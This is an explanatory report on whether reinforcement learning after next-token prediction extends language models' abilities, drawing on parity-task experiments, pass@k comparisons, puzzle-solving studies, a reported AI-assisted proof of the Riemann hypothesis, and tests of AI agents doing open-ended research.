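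Averaging forecasts helps less than good search, but it is easy to do. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, averaging ten forecasts reduced the Brier score by 6.6% with no new information. Giving a model the market price helps far more than either. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs of the same models with and without the market price, and the typical index was 68.1 with it and 51.5 without. Wang and colleagues' agents gained an average of 3.4 points from search, though on different questions.

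## Whether reinforcement learning carries models past what prediction taught

Like the strongest systems of 2026, the forecasting model that learned from the outcomes of news events was trained first on prediction and then with rewards for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards give a model new abilities or make it use old ones more reliably.

### Two kinds of update

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, writes the two kinds of training as nearly identical loops. In both, the optimiser makes certain tokens more probable after the tokens before them. In prediction, those tokens come from an existing text $x$. In reinforcement learning, the model generated them itself in an attempt $y$ at a task $z$, and the reward determines the size and direction of the change. In a simple version, the two updates are proportional to

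$$\nabla\log q(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log q(y\mid z)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average reward over several attempts at the same task. If a model makes eight attempts and two succeed, the average is 0.25. Each success then gets a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

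At temperature 1, a perfect predictor is right only as often as the people it learned from, as with the chess models. Reinforcement learning instead gives the highest reward to a model that is right every time, however rare its solutions are in human writing. It also trains the model on prefixes made of its own earlier tokens, which avoids the mismatch between teacher forcing and rollout. However, it can provide much less feedback per token, since a 5,000-token attempt may receive a single reward, while a 5,000-token text supplies a correct answer for every token.

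Developers can also combine next-token prediction with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes out some reasoning before it guesses the next token of an ordinary text, and receives a reward if the guess matches the actual token.

### A task that prediction learns only from worked examples

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied both stages on one small task, which is to multiply a string of numbers that are all +1 or −1. The answer, called the parity, is −1 if the string has an odd number of −1s. Each training sequence gives the string and then either the answer alone or every running product:

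| Kind of answer | What follows the string −1, +1, +1, −1, +1 |
|---|---|
| Short | +1 |
| Long | −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 |

The long answer is easy to learn because each step only multiplies the previous product by one more number. The short answer is very hard to learn because changing any one number flips it, so someone who knows 49 of the 50 numbers can still only guess. As with the star graphs, a partly correct method lowers the loss no more than guessing does. Memorising doesn't help either, since 50 numbers can form about $10^{15}$ different strings.

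The researchers trained small transformers on strings of 50 numbers. When 75% of the training answers were long, the models soon solved the task. When only 25% were long, their accuracy was still about 50%, or chance level, after 12.8 million sequences. Even a shallow transformer can represent the rule, so the network's size was not the obstacle. With strings of only 11 or 12 numbers, models trained by prediction alone eventually learned the task.

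These accuracies come from greedy decoding, in which the program always picks the most probable token. When sampled at temperature 1 instead, the model trained on 25% long answers wrote long answers a quarter of the time and got them right. The rest of the time it guessed and was right half the time, so its accuracy was $0.25+0.75/2$, or 62.5%. The model had learned the method and used it as often as it appeared in the training data, which is what accurate prediction requires.

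Greedy decoding hid this ability for a simple reason. A long answer begins by repeating the first number in the string, and a short answer begins with the same value half the time by chance. If $p$ is the share of long answers, then once the model has written that first number, the probability of continuing is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

At $p=0.25$, the probability of continuing after the first token is 40%, so a greedy model stops there. Continuing becomes more likely than stopping when $p$ exceeds one third, and in the experiments accuracy jumped at about that value.

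### Why rewards lengthen the answers

Tsilivis and colleagues then rewarded the models for correct answers. Greedy accuracy rose from 50% to 100% after very little further training, and the typical answer grew from 1 token to 50, although the reward did not depend on length.

This happens because long answers are almost always right and short ones are right half the time. If the model trains only on its own correct answers, the share of long answers in its training data rises from $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, by the same arithmetic as before. This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. Starting from 25%, the share rises to 40%, 57% and 73%, so it passes one third after a single round. If long answers began at one in a million, passing one third would take 19 rounds, and the model would need millions of attempts in the early rounds to produce any long answers.

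Rewards did not help a model that had not yet learned the steps. When the researchers switched to rewards too early, its answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

The same recipe worked on harder tasks. Accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers could go from about 0% to 100% after the switch. Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems, only 5% of which came with worked solutions. With rewards, it quickly matched a model trained on worked solutions to all the problems, then surpassed it. By the end, its solutions no longer looked like those in the fine-tuning data. The researchers suspect that the model was drawing on its original pretraining.

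In the parity task, the model learned the method through prediction, and the rewards made it use that method. The set-up guarantees this, because the training data contain correct worked examples from the start. The task shows how rewards can produce a dramatic improvement without adding a new method, but it can't show that they never add one.

### Giving the base model more attempts

One way to look for a model's hidden abilities is to let it try each problem many times and measure pass@$k$, the share of problems it solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this measure to compare models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reward training.

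With one attempt at each problem, the reward-trained models did better than the base models they started from, in one case by nearly 30%. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On the mathematics test Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on a single attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts. On a set of problems from AIME, a US mathematics contest, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the reward-trained model could.

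An invented case with two problems shows how the curves can cross. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, it solves it within $k$ independent attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose the base model's chances are 30% on an easy problem and 2% on a hard one, and reward training changes them to 90% and 0.01%:

| Attempts | Base model, average of both problems | After reward training |
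|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 51% |

With many attempts, both models solve the easy problem, so the comparison depends on the hard one. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point more generally.

A model may also reach the right number through bad reasoning. In the parity task, guessing succeeds within ten attempts 99.9% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest school problems that the models had solved. Each model had solved 25 of these. The base model gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them, and the reward-trained model did so for 23. The programming results are similar, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests in those tasks.

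Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model trains on worked solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast raised the success rate at every number of attempts. Distillation is ordinary next-token prediction on new text, so in this comparison it was prediction, rather than reinforcement learning, that extended what a model could do. They limit their conclusion to the methods of the time and suggest that longer training or better exploration might change it.

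### Problems the starting model never solved

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) report the opposite result in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They based their puzzles on Manufactoria, an old computer game about factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a new programming language for the solutions so that no model could have seen a solution before. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, which had already had some post-training, solved none of these in 128 attempts.

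The model learned nothing when the researchers rewarded only complete solutions, because it never produced one. They began instead with partial credit for each test case that a program passed. Once the model occasionally produced a full solution, they went back to rewarding only those. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

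The partial credit was essential, but it did not always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the model's score stayed at zero. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were similar enough to the harder ones. Puzzles about matching patterns prepared the model for this family, while equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested how far such learning carries over by rewarding a model for writing programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70% on problems that combined features it had practised only separately. The rate was in single digits on much harder versions of the practised problems, and it stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those with a ball whose path repeats perfectly.

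*AuXSpec* (2026), a later study, also found that the starting model did not catch up with the reward-trained version. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Within 256 attempts, the reward-trained version solved 96.3% of the problems and the starting model solved 85.7%. The reward-trained version solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the reward-trained version had few problems left to solve.

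### Reliability and reach

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the training. Most released models seem to have had the kind of reward training Yue and colleagues described. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the thinking models they started from, on physics and mathematics. When the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in score came from whether a model finished within it. When the limit was generous, the gain came mainly from more often solving problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points. Yang then examined 144 physics problems that only the reward-trained models had solved, and just 3.5% held up.

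That comparison used only eight attempts per problem. Its starting models had already learned to reason at length, mostly by distillation, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined where in individual answers the gain from reward training arises. The training had raised a small model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers had the base model write the answers and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' most probable tokens differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35% of the gain. Inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the later substitutions.

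In the experiment, the gain came from a small number of decisions. This does not establish that the base model could already do 96% of the work. A beginner who got a grandmaster's advice on the few decisive moves of a chess game would also play much better, yet most of the skill would still be in the advice. Whether those few decisions amount to a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

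Pass@$k$ has a similar limit. One valid solution proves that a model can produce one, but after 128 failures we can't tell whether its chance of success per attempt is zero or one in 10,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even sampling tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

Reliability and ability are also hard to separate on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps on 37% of attempts. At 90% per step, its chance of completing all 100 even once in 256 attempts is only 0.7%. If rewards raise a model's accuracy per step from 90% to 99%, the model learns no new kind of step, but it can now complete tasks that were practically impossible for it before.

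### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

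Nobody had published a proof before, so Claude could not have learned one from published text. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft of a different attempt, made without AI. That draft did not become public until hours after Alpöge's announcement, and others are still checking it. Claude's result therefore rules out the strong form of the frequency view, at least for systems trained in both stages.

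It is one of many successes. Williams lists a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow in September, and 706 results that OpenAI released together in October. Hundreds of proofs can't all be luck, though nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts failed.

It is harder to say how much of the Riemann proof was new thinking. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude tried the problem and failed, but improved a known result about how many of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis. In October OpenAI proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. The mathematician Jonathan Keating still called the full proof a "very big leap forward" in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. Williams notes that the proof is so long and rough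 that nobody can yet say whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians hoped for.

Alpöge also contributed. In the statement quoted in Hot Air's *Mathematician Claims to Have Solved the Riemann Hypothesis With AI Help* (2026), he says he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the corresponding real setting, after which Claude went far ahead of him. Expert guidance is not always necessary. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* describes a 23-year-old with no advanced training who got a proof from ChatGPT that used a method no human had thought of.

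None of this shows which stage of training was responsible. Prediction gave Claude its knowledge of number theory and of how mathematicians argue. Reinforcement learning may have taught it new ways to search for a proof, or may only have made each step reliable enough to complete an enormous proof. To tell which, researchers would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and guidance. Counting attempts would not settle the question, because even a system with a 99.9999% chance of writing each line correctly would have only a one in 24 million chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row. A program that checks the lines and lets the system try again greatly improves those odds, so the checking, rather than either kind of training, may explain some of the success.

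The proof also falls short of the Einstein test, and Williams thinks the ability behind it may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

### Tasks without an answer key

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The unpublished papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

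The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems for reviews, which raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, but they needed to redesign the experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

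Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Developers have since released stronger models, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly.

We would expect a gap of this kind if rewards matter a great deal, because a program can check a proof but can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking. The prediction stage may also contribute. Published papers seldom describe the abandoned designs and false starts that led to them, so worked examples of changing course are probably rare in the training text, as the long answers were in the parity task. In that task, rewards could make up for the rarity because a program could check which attempts had succeeded.
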